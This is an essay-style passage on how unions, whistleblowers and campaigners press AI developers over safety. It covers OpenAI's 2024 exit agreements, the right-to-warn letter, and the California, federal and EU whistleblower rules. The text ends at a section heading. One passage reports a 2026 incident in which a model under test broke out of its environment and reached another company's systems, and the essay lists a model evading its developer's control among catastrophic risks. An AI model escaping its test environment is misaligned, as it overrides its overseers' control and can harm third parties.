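# Outside pressure on AI developers over safety: unions, whistleblowers and public campaigns

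## The actors, the idea of civil repair and how to judge results

Outside pressure on AI developers is the effort by people with no formal power over these companies to change how the companies handle the safety of their systems. Since 2018, trade unions, whistleblowers, campaign groups, bereaved families and charities have all tried this, over issues ranging from military contracts to how chatbots talk to teenagers. None of them can vote out a board or pass a law, but they can persuade the people who do have those powers, or make it harder for a company to continue as it is. Sociologists have studied similar efforts against churches, banks and newspapers, and much of their vocabulary comes from Jeffrey Alexander of Yale University.

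### Who applies the pressure

Unions have members, money and, where an employer recognises them, a right to bargain. Whistleblowers, current or former employees who disclose wrongdoing or danger, have knowledge that outsiders cannot easily get. They seldom manage alone, so support groups provide lawyers, funds and a safe route to a regulator or journalist. Campaign groups such as PauseAI, which demonstrates for a halt to the training of more powerful models, have time and a single purpose. Bereaved families can show the public how a particular person was harmed, and they can sue. Charities, especially those that work on child protection, could often get the attention of ministers and newspapers long before chatbots existed.

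Employees of an AI developer can be a source of outside pressure even though they work inside the company. In *Communicative Institutions*, a chapter of his 2006 book *The Civil Sphere*, Alexander defines civil associations as groups that have "stepped outside the role structures of noncivil institutions" (businesses, families, churches, local communities) to win over the public. He includes the public arm of trade unions. By this test, a researcher acts as an employee when she takes a worry to her manager, and as a citizen when she signs an open letter, testifies to a legislature or asks a union to take up the matter.

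In *Book Review*, an assessment of Alexander's later work, Villegas uses the phrase "dual membership" for people who belong both to the institution at fault and to the wider public. They know what went wrong and can describe it in terms that outsiders care about.

Alexander accepts that associations usually want something for themselves, and asks only that they justify it in terms that apply to everybody. A union that wants better pay for data workers meets this standard if it argues publicly that low pay makes AI systems less safe. Groups that rely on force do not meet it, whatever their cause.

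### The civil sphere and civil repair

Alexander uses the term "civil sphere" for the part of society held together by shared standards of fairness and openness. Markets, states, families and churches are separate spheres with their own aims. The civil sphere's aim is solidarity among strangers, and people in it describe each other and institutions in opposed terms, such as honest or deceitful, open or secretive, and independent or servile. Arguments about AI companies use the same terms. For example, a campaigner who calls a developer secretive is appealing to a standard unrelated to whether its products work.

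Two sets of institutions carry this language into the rest of society. The communicative institutions are the mass media, opinion polls and civil associations, which Alexander describes as having influence rather than control. He counts fiction among the media. Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, for example, sold more than 300,000 copies in under a year and prompted people to form antislavery associations. The regulative institutions are law, public office, political parties and elections, which can also punish. "Office" here means the principle that power belongs to the post and not to the person who holds it, so voters can accuse a minister who ignores a public wrong of failing in the job.

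Companies use these institutions too, and Alexander's best example is a case where the industry won. When President Clinton proposed to reorganise American health care in September 1993, the insurers' trade association was in poor shape, and the five biggest insurers had left it. The association ran television advertisements in which a fictional couple, Harry and Louise, worried that the plan would force people to buy insurance through government bodies. Within six months of the plan's launch, 15 percent of poll respondents had moved from support to opposition. By August 1994 Democratic leaders in Congress had abandoned the plan. Alexander concludes that the insurers' power was discursive, not material. That seems too strong, since three waves of television advertising cost more than most patients' groups could have raised. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the insurers made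 progress by talking about choice and would have made none by talking about their incomes. Patients who later organised against for-profit health plans learned the same lesson and called their demands a "patient's bill of rights".

Civil repair is what happens when a powerful institution does harm and the public, its associations and the law respond by changing it. Villegas places it between technocratic reform and revolution. The cases in Alexander's 2024 book *Civil Repair* include women's suffrage, the American civil rights movement and #MeToo. Richard Nixon was no feminist and owed the women's movement nothing, but by the 1970s feminist organisations and journalists had made women's rights so prominent that he had to take the resulting public opinion into account. A company's leaders may likewise give way without agreeing, in which case their private views are a poor guide to what the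 company will do.

### The stages of a scandal: phone hacking

Most institutional harm never reaches the public. Bishops deal with bad priests, and editors deal with bad reporters. Alexander uses "societalization" for the moment when a problem that an institution has handled privately becomes a scandal for the whole society. The word is older than his usage, and *Eight theories of societalization* (2019), a critique of that usage, lists six earlier theories, two of which precede his by more than a century. In *What Makes a Social Crisis?*, a Spanish review of Alexander's book of the same name, Beriain and Gil-Gimeno (2020) identify his central claim, that problems become crises only when they leave their own sphere and endanger society.

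Alexander set out the sequence in a 2018 article, *The Societalization of Social Problems*, and expanded it in the 2019 book. Another review, Sparf's *Jeffrey C. Alexander, What Makes a Social Crisis?*, lists the five stages as steady state, code switch, material regulation, backlash and return to steady state. The scandal itself is the code switch, when people stop judging a practice by the institution's own customs and start judging it by civil standards.

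Alexander's *What Makes a Social Crisis?* has a chapter on the British phone-hacking affair, in which tabloid reporters listened to other people's voicemail. The affair fits the stages well.

The steady state covers the early 2000s, when hacking went on and press misconduct was mostly left to the Press Complaints Commission, which the newspaper industry ran itself.

The scandal broke in July 2011, when the public learned that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. Once its full scale was clear, the scandal closed the newspaper and triggered the Leveson Inquiry into the culture, practice and ethics of the press (Brock, 2012).

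The inquiry was the core of the regulatory response. Street et al. recount that Lord Justice Leveson and his team heard 337 witnesses over sixteen months and took written evidence from 300 more. His report, more than a million words long, identified systematic abuse of the journalists' code of conduct and found the existing regulation inadequate. He proposed a new press regulator, backed by statute, that newspapers would join voluntarily and have financial incentives to join.

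The backlash centred on the statute, with defenders of the press arguing that a free press must be independent of the state. According to Stanford Humanities Center's *The Leveson Inquiry*, the Prime Minister, David Cameron, was reluctant to accept the recommendations in full because they included legislation, and hacking victims accused him of betrayal.

The return to a steady state took until March 2018. Fenton reports in *Regulation is Freedom* that the government then announced it would repeal Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which was meant to push newspapers towards an approved regulator by exposing those outside it to their opponents' legal costs. It would also drop the second part of the Leveson inquiry, on corrupt relations between police and press. Fenton sees the announcement as an attempt to shelve Leveson's recommendations for good.

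At the end of 2012, the results so far were a closed newspaper, a damning report and a law on the way. Six years later the newspaper was still closed, but the legal incentive had never come into force.

Sparf points out that Alexander's theory focuses on bold journalists and steadfast lawyers and hardly mentions activists and whistleblowers. This gap matters a good deal for AI companies. Reporters could explain a hacked voicemail to anybody, but they would find it harder to explain a laboratory's internal safety tests without help from somebody from the laboratory.

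The sociologist Alan Wolfe raised a more basic objection in *Social Skills*, his review of *The Civil Sphere* in The New Republic. He argued that nearly everything in the book can be explained without Alexander's concept. He attributed the American civil rights laws of the 1960s largely to the aftermath of President Kennedy's assassination and to Lyndon Johnson's skill at pressuring members of Congress. Johnson's skill does not explain why civil rights had reached the top of his agenda, so the objection does not refute the theory. It is still a fair warning, because an observer who has learned to look for civil repair starts to see it in any reform that follows a scandal, including reforms that would have happened for other reasons.

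### A small, technical and largely closed industry

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and there are few of them. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group that opposes the industry's current direction, named Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the key players. The list had barely changed in two years. It overstates the number of independent firms, because Microsoft backs OpenAI while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. It also leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, over whom campaigners in London or San Francisco have little influence. Training these models takes enormous computing power, very large quantities of data and researchers whom a few firms compete to hire. Judging their dangers also takes specialists, for instance to decide whether a model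 could help someone make a biological weapon.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They also publish system cards, which are reports on tests and risks released with a new model. They generally do not release the training data, the weights of their leading models (the numbers that make up a trained system), much of the raw test evidence or the arguments made before a launch decision. So the companies choose most of what the public learns about the risks of their products.

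The small number of firms helps campaigners because a scandal immediately attaches to a well-known name. But it also means that a customer or researcher who leaves one developer in disgust has few places to go, and may end up with a rival that does the same thing or that the first company partly funds.

### Five channels, and the choice between exit and voice

Pressure has to reach a company through something the company needs. There are five main channels.

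- Staff recruitment and retention. Skilled researchers are scarce and rivals want them, so a developer that loses their trust pays in higher salaries and lost time. The channel carries much less force for contract workers, such as people who label training data, whom a company can replace more easily.
- Customers. One cancelled subscription costs a developer almost nothing. A mass cancellation is visible, and a large business or government buyer can set conditions before it signs.
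- Courts and officials. A lawsuit can bring damages, and it can also force internal documents into the open, which in a closed industry may be worth more. Regulators and state attorneys general can investigate under laws that already exist.
- Legislation. A new statute binds every developer within its reach, including those that no campaigner ever singled out. It is slow to arrive, and the companies lobby over its wording.
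- Reputation. Bad publicity rarely costs a developer much directly. It works mostly by way of the other channels, since job candidates, buyers, judges and legislators all read the news.

Courts, officials and legislation belong to what Alexander calls regulative institutions, while communicative institutions deal with reputation. Staff and customers belong to the market, where a civil argument has no authority and matters only if enough individuals act on it.

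*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguishes two ways individuals can respond to an organisation they are unhappy with. Exit means leaving, as when a worker resigns or a customer buys elsewhere. Voice means trying to change the organisation, by anything from a private complaint to a public protest. The possibility of exit strengthens voice because managers listen more closely to people who could leave, but actual exit can weaken voice because those who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had already moved their freight to the road, and the railway could absorb the loss because it had public money behind it. Loyalty slows people's departure and so gives voice more time to work. Hirschman places boycotts on the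 border between exit and voice, since the customer leaves but promises to return if the company changes.

Hirschman also saw that some exits are incomplete. Someone who quits an organisation that produces a public harm still lives with the harm, and so has a reason to resign publicly and keep pressing for change from outside. A safety researcher who thinks her employer's models endanger everyone is in this position. This is why the terms on which people leave AI companies matter. A non-disparagement clause, which forbids a departing employee to criticise the company, removes voice as an option after exit.

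### Four questions for every case

What did the campaigners demand? What changed? Would it have changed anyway? Did the change last?

A concession is a change a company makes that matches, in whole or in part, what campaigners asked for, whether or not the demand was wise. The demand needs to be specific and dated before the company's response. If campaigners asked only that a developer "act responsibly", nearly any announcement will seem to satisfy them. Wolfe complained in The New Republic that Alexander's scheme favours movements on the left and hardly discusses the campaign against abortion, whose members are just as sure that they are repairing society. Counting concessions avoids that bias, but it doesn't show whether anyone is safer.

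A campaign may lead to a statement by an executive, a written policy, a change in practice or a duty that a court can enforce, and it helps to separate these when judging results. Practice matters most for safety but is the hardest to observe in a closed company. Often the only evidence is the published policy as it read before and after the campaign.

The hardest of the four questions to settle is whether the change would have happened anyway. Useful evidence includes whether the company had plans that predate the campaign, whether rivals under no such pressure did the same thing, whether the change was also profitable, and what insiders or lawsuit documents show about the decision. There are too few firms for a proper comparison group, and pressure from staff, courts and the press may arrive in the same month. Participants' accounts are also unreliable. Campaigners like to claim victories,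 while a company may deny that it gave way, for fear of inviting more demands, or boast that it listened. In many cases the evidence will show at most that the campaign contributed.

To judge whether a change lasted, someone has to check again after press coverage ends. About seven years passed between the phone-hacking scandal and the government's retreat from the reforms that followed, which is longer than most of the AI campaigns have existed. A company can quickly rewrite a voluntary policy on its own, whereas undoing a statute or a court settlement requires other people's consent and usually leaves a public record. It is too early to know whether most of the concessions developers made in 2026 will last.

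## OpenAI's exit agreements and the whistleblower laws that followed

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose much of what they had earned. The company dropped the practice within a week. Legislators took much longer to address the wider problem that staff who report a danger in a model often have no legal protection. California passed a law in 2025, the European Union extended its existing whistleblower rules to AI in 2026, and a US federal bill was still pending in Congress in November 2026.

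### The clause and its price

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. The units "vested", meaning that employees earned them gradually by staying at the company. Because OpenAI was private, employees could turn the units into cash only when it arranged a sale.

OpenAI gave departing employees a release to sign. It contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date and barred them from revealing that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity units. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from later sales, which would let them keep their units but make those units nearly useless.

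Many companies ask for a promise like this in return for severance pay, and an employee who refuses is no worse off than before the offer. Under OpenAI's version, employees who refused could lose pay they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, refused to sign the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He had said publicly that the equity was most of his family's wealth.

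Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, had resigned that week, and people were already asking why former staff said so little. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision allowing this and that it should not have been in any document. A few days later Piper published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity units. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested units and released them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the clause bound both sides.

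OpenAI probably would not have dropped the terms that month on its own. It had shown no sign of planning to change them, and it moved within a day of the first article. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, and if so, he couldn't have been planning to withdraw it. Press coverage was the immediate cause of the change, and Kokotajlo's refusal gave reporters a named person and a sum of money to write about. Like phone hacking, the affair was easy to explain to readers with no technical knowledge.

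The controversy also affected at least one rival, Anthropic. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, though never ones tied to vested equity. He said Anthropic had been removing the clauses since June and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised a safety concern. His admission followed questions from forum users, not press reports based on leaked documents.

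### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of information about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves. They asked developers to commit to four principles:

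1. A company will not make or enforce an agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise risk concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let staff raise such concerns in public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
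4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI's retreat in May, before the letter, had already met much of the first principle. The fourth goes much further than the others. It would allow an employee to decide that internal channels had failed and then give company secrets to a newspaper. A company can object that a researcher may be wrong about the danger, or that the material itself could help someone steal or misuse a model. The signatories answered that this exception to confidentiality should last only until an adequate process exists. The second principle is therefore central, because a company with a channel that people trust would have little to fear from the fourth.

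In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to a whistleblower's reward. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to it, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The complainants needed to show only that a contract was too broad, not that a model was dangerous. But because the rule covers only reports of securities violations, the complaint could do little for a researcher whose concern about a model had nothing to do with investors.

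OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. In October 2024 it published its internal policy on raising concerns.

The complainants had also sent their material to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower law for decades. He wrote to Altman that summer about the restrictive agreements and introduced a bill the next year. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a release from the office of his co-sponsor, Senator Chris Coons, gives AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements as the reason for the bill. The link between the scandal and the federal bill is therefore fairly clear. Its link to California's law is less so, because SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill there, already had whistleblower provisions in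 February 2024, three months before Vox's report.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law did not help

The United States has no single whistleblower statute. Congress has passed protections one industry at a time, usually after a disaster. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. An employee of a private company is generally protected only if her complaint falls under one of these laws, each of which covers a particular kind of wrongdoing. California's general whistleblower statute is broader, but it too is limited to lawbreaking.

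The Whistleblower Protection Act gives federal employees better protection, because it also covers them if they disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even where nobody has broken a law. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, relied on it when she lost her job after telling the Washington Post that staff shortages were endangering the public. In 2010 a federal appeals court said that whether a danger qualifies depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. Chambers got her job back the following year.

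No equivalent existed for AI company staff, apart from some state laws. According to Sayidali and colleagues, state laws generally protect only reports of legal violations, with New York's the exception. They illustrate the gap with a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under test broke out of its environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her.

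To see what each of the new laws would do, suppose a safety researcher at a developer in San Francisco finds in testing that a new model gives useful help to people trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Her managers have seen the results, think the safeguards are good enough, and set a launch date. Nobody has broken a law. She disagrees with her managers and reports her view to someone, and the company fires her.

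Before 2026, if an employee wanted to warn that a model might cause deaths, her lawyer would have had to look for a violation of some existing law. If the company had told customers the model was safe, that was perhaps deceptive advertising, and if it had told investors, perhaps securities fraud. Either argument might have worked, but she would have had to find it, and reasonably believe it, before she spoke.

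The three main responses to this problem differ on nearly every point.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Employees of frontier developers whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever the employer's size | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work |
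| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk"; a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Actual or very likely breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, a colleague with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, a colleague with power to act | An internal channel, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public, on conditions |
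| Remedies | A civil action, an injunction and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Set by national law; the employer must justify the dismissal |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending in November 2026 | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but it listed whistleblower protections and outside testing among the key ways to make the industry more open. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047.

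SB 53's whistleblower provisions bar frontier developers from using rules or contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures in the table, and from retaliating against employees who make them. Large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

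That last rule, on the burden of proof, matters because motive is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues recall that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. An outsider has almost no way of telling who is right. When the facts remain unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses.

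The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

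The law works fairly well for the researcher in the test case. It covers her because her job is to assess risk. Help with a pathogen is on the list, and an outbreak could easily pass the threshold. She could go to the attorney general and would need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial.

She may have a second argument. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company has committed in its framework not to release a model with this capability, the launch breaks the law after all. But the company writes the framework and can word it loosely, which weakens the argument.

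Small changes to the facts would leave her with much less protection. A product engineer who saw the same test results would probably fall outside the definition of a covered employee, as would a contractor hired to attack the model before launch. If the danger were a chatbot that encourages suicidal users one at a time, no single incident would reach 50 people. If she had taken her warning to a journalist, the whistleblower provisions would not help her, because they don't cover disclosures to the press. SB 53 would stop a company from using an exit agreement to keep covered staff away from the attorney general, but it doesn't prohibit a promise not to criticise the company in public, which is what OpenAI asked of Kokotajlo.

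Winshell's (2025) investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the law's narrow coverage partly to late amendments that reduced who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought. The vetoed SB 1047 had a broader definition of employee that included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. Winshell's headline seems too harsh for the safety researchers the law does cover, who now have protection they lacked before. It is fair for other workers at these companies, especially those who have heard that California protects AI whistleblowers and don't know that the law's definitions exclude them.

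Sayidali and colleagues make a related criticism of the threshold, contrasting it with the lower one in the federal bill. They are not neutral, since one of them, Karl Koch, runs an organisation that advises such employees, but the wording does differ.

### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate on 15 May 2025 with Coons and four other senators, two from each party. A House version followed, with the Republican Jay Obernolte as lead sponsor, according to *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), which the law firm Fisher Phillips wrote for its corporate clients.

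The bill adapts the standard for government employees. A covered person may report a breach of federal law, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. It also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, which is likely to appeal to senators whose main worry is China.

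In the test case, the researcher could report the planned launch to a regulator, a member of Congress or her own manager, and she would not have to be right. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the requirement as good faith. The bill's wording, "reasonably believes", is somewhat stricter, because a sincere belief would not be enough if nobody with her training could have drawn the same conclusion from the tests.

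The company could answer that it did respond, by adding safeguards and holding a review, and that she merely disagreed with the result. The case would then depend on the word "appropriately", which judges with no background in biosecurity would have to interpret. The company could also call the danger speculative. The court in the Chambers case asked how likely the harm was and how soon it might come, which are hard questions to answer about a model that might someday help someone make a weapon. Sayidali and colleagues reply that courts have never read the standard to require a catastrophe before an employee may speak. That is right, but government employees have mostly warned about familiar harms, such as those from understaffed parks, so courts have had little practice judging risks that nobody has seen happen.

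The bill again does not cover reports to the press or to outside safety organisations, though the right-to-warn letter had asked for both. OpenAI accused three safety researchers of reporting to such organisations when it dismissed them in 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On press reports, the bill gives the staff of private companies less protection than the government's own employees have, since Chambers won her case after talking to a newspaper.

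If the company retaliates against a whistleblower, she can complain to the Department of Labor. If the department has not ruled within 180 days, she can take the case to a federal jury. A whistleblower who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and the company cannot force her into arbitration, which would keep the dispute out of public view.

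The bill gives employees up to six years to sue, which Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) presents as an advance on the three years that government employees have. But employees must first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, and the bill borrows the procedure for that from an aviation safety law, which allows 90 days. Unless the sponsors change this, an employee who takes a few months to find a lawyer may miss the deadline.

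It is also uncertain whether the bill would have prevented the threat against Kokotajlo. It forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", which a court could read to include the cancellation of vested equity. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might instead treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value. The bill does not name equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation, which is odd because a scandal about them prompted it. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that does.

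According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in support of the bill, but his Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee did not advance it. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which often carries measures that would stall alone because Congress passes it every year. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on the original by adding contractors, although the bill as introduced already covers independent contractors.

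In late September 2026 Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy had tried the same procedure to pass a requirement that advanced models have an emergency off switch. Rand Paul blocked it, arguing that Congress should first understand the technology better, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. Grassley's attempt also failed, and his bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

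*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress had not finished the defence bill at the start of December, and that the November elections had given Democrats majorities in both houses from January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. The new majority may not hurt the whistleblower bill, since half of its original Senate sponsors are Democrats and the party's incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. But Grassley, the bill's most persistent advocate, would probably lose the chair of the Judiciary Committee. The American Prospect suggested that whistleblower protection has come this far partly because Grassley is comfortable with this kind of regulation. It requires no new agency and doesn't tell companies how to build anything.

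### Federal pre-emption and the state laws

Congress could also weaken what California has done. Federal law can override, or "pre-empt", state law on the same subject, and developers have lobbied for a single national standard. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a measure that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, reported that part of the measure would block states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

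Whether that would remove SB 53's whistleblower rules depends on wording that the negotiators had not settled. California put these rules in its labour code, so the state could argue that they regulate employment rather than AI models. A developer would reply that the protection depends on a definition of catastrophic risk, so the state is regulating that risk. If Congress pre-empted the state rules and passed nothing in their place, the researcher in the test case would again need a violation to report, as she did in 2025.

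Grassley's bill contains no pre-emption clause, so on its own it would add federal rights to the state ones. Whistleblowers could lose protection if Congress passed a broader law that pre-empted state laws and had weaker whistleblower terms. One bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section, which Sayidali and colleagues rate below Grassley's text.

A reworked version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, Lau and colleagues note, citing Politico. That would leave more state laws in force, but someone would have to decide which law is stricter. Grassley's bill covers more people and more dangers than SB 53, but lacks SB 53's requirement for an anonymous channel with reports to the directors. A court might displace that requirement if it compared the two laws as a whole, but would keep it if it compared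 them clause by clause.

### The European rules

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in specified fields. It also requires companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the act.

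The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. People can send information in any official EU language, with the option to remain anonymous, and exchange messages with the office's staff through an encrypted system. Employees could therefore report breaches of the AI Act to the office for about nine months before the directive protected them for doing so.

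European law may protect the researcher in the test case better than the American laws do. It protects reports of breaches, and she has no breach to point to, but the AI Act prohibits much of what she fears. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and help with biological weapons is a standard example. If she reasonably believes the safeguards are inadequate, she is reporting a possible breach, and the EU whistleblower directive covers breaches that have occurred or are very likely to. It also covers conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act's purpose includes a high level of protection for health and safety, so her lawyer could argue that inadequate safeguards are covered even if they are lawful.

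The directive also lets an employee go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. If the company dismisses her, it must show that it had other grounds. She isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, and no contract can take these rights away. These protections are close to the fourth principle of the right-to-warn letter, and no American proposal goes as far.

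National laws carry out the directive and national courts apply it, so its protection depends on where a researcher works. A researcher in Paris or Dublin can rely on it. One in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, as anyone can, but if her employer then dismisses her, a Californian court will not apply French law to help her. Most staff of the leading American developers work in the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. Since 1998, British law has protected workers who report a reasonable belief that somebody's health or safety is in danger, whether or not there is an offence, but it does not protect their colleagues in California.

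### Who helps a whistleblower

Even a good whistleblower law is hard to use without help. A researcher with a safety concern needs to know whether it is sound, which law might cover it, who may lawfully hear it, and how she will support herself. If she asks the wrong person, she may break her contract before she has any protection. The groups that help with this used to serve mostly other industries, but a few now work specifically on AI.

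The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded and manages, is an independent nonprofit for employees of frontier companies. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions to outside experts without giving their names or any confidential details. Checking their reasoning with specialists could also help employees legally, by making it easier to show that their beliefs were reasonable. The organisation also lobbies, and Koch writes for the press. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treated OpenAI's dismissals that year as evidence against self-regulation.

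Psst, a nonprofit that mainly serves people in technology companies and government, runs an encrypted digital safe. An employee deposits what she knows, and the organisation's lawyers look for other deposits that describe the same problem. She can wait to act until she is one of several. This suits a secretive company, where each person may have seen only part of the problem and a lone critic is easy to identify. American labour law also gives some protection to employees who act together over their working conditions, although a model's danger to outsiders may not count as a working condition.

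The Signals Network assists people who have decided to speak out or have already done so. It arranges legal and psychological help and advice on security and the media, and has supported former employees of several large technology companies. The Government Accountability Project, a much older group in Washington, represents whistleblowers from government and industry. The thirteen signatories of 2024 had less organised help from the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who advised them without charge.

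The National Whistleblower Center concentrates on legislation. It counts Senator Chuck Grassley's bill among its major campaigns and has described it as active but stalled in committee. Its chairman, Stephen Kohn, called insiders such as the right-to-warn signatories "the heart and soul of accountability". Grassley's office listed the center, Psst and The Signals Network among the bill's supporters. These organisations advise whistleblowers and also campaign for the laws that whistleblowers would use, so they know well where the laws fail and have an interest in having more of them.

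In the summer of 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative and a coalition of other groups and academics began a campaign, Publish Your Policies, that asked frontier developers to make their internal whistleblowing policies public. Publishing these policies is common in other safety-critical industries, and it does a company little harm, since the policy should contain no secrets. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had found that summer that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed that had published its full policy. The institute added that OpenAI had done so only after the press exposed its non-disparagement clauses.

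A published policy doesn't show how a company treats the people who use it. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many reports came in, what happened to them, and how many of the people who made them still work there. SB 53 requires companies to give some of this information to their directors, and from 2027 the California attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports his office receives. Published policies do let a researcher with offers from two developers compare whom each policy lets her contact and whether it covers her after she leaves, while she can still ask for better terms.

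## Military contracts: Google staff protests and the ChatGPT boycott

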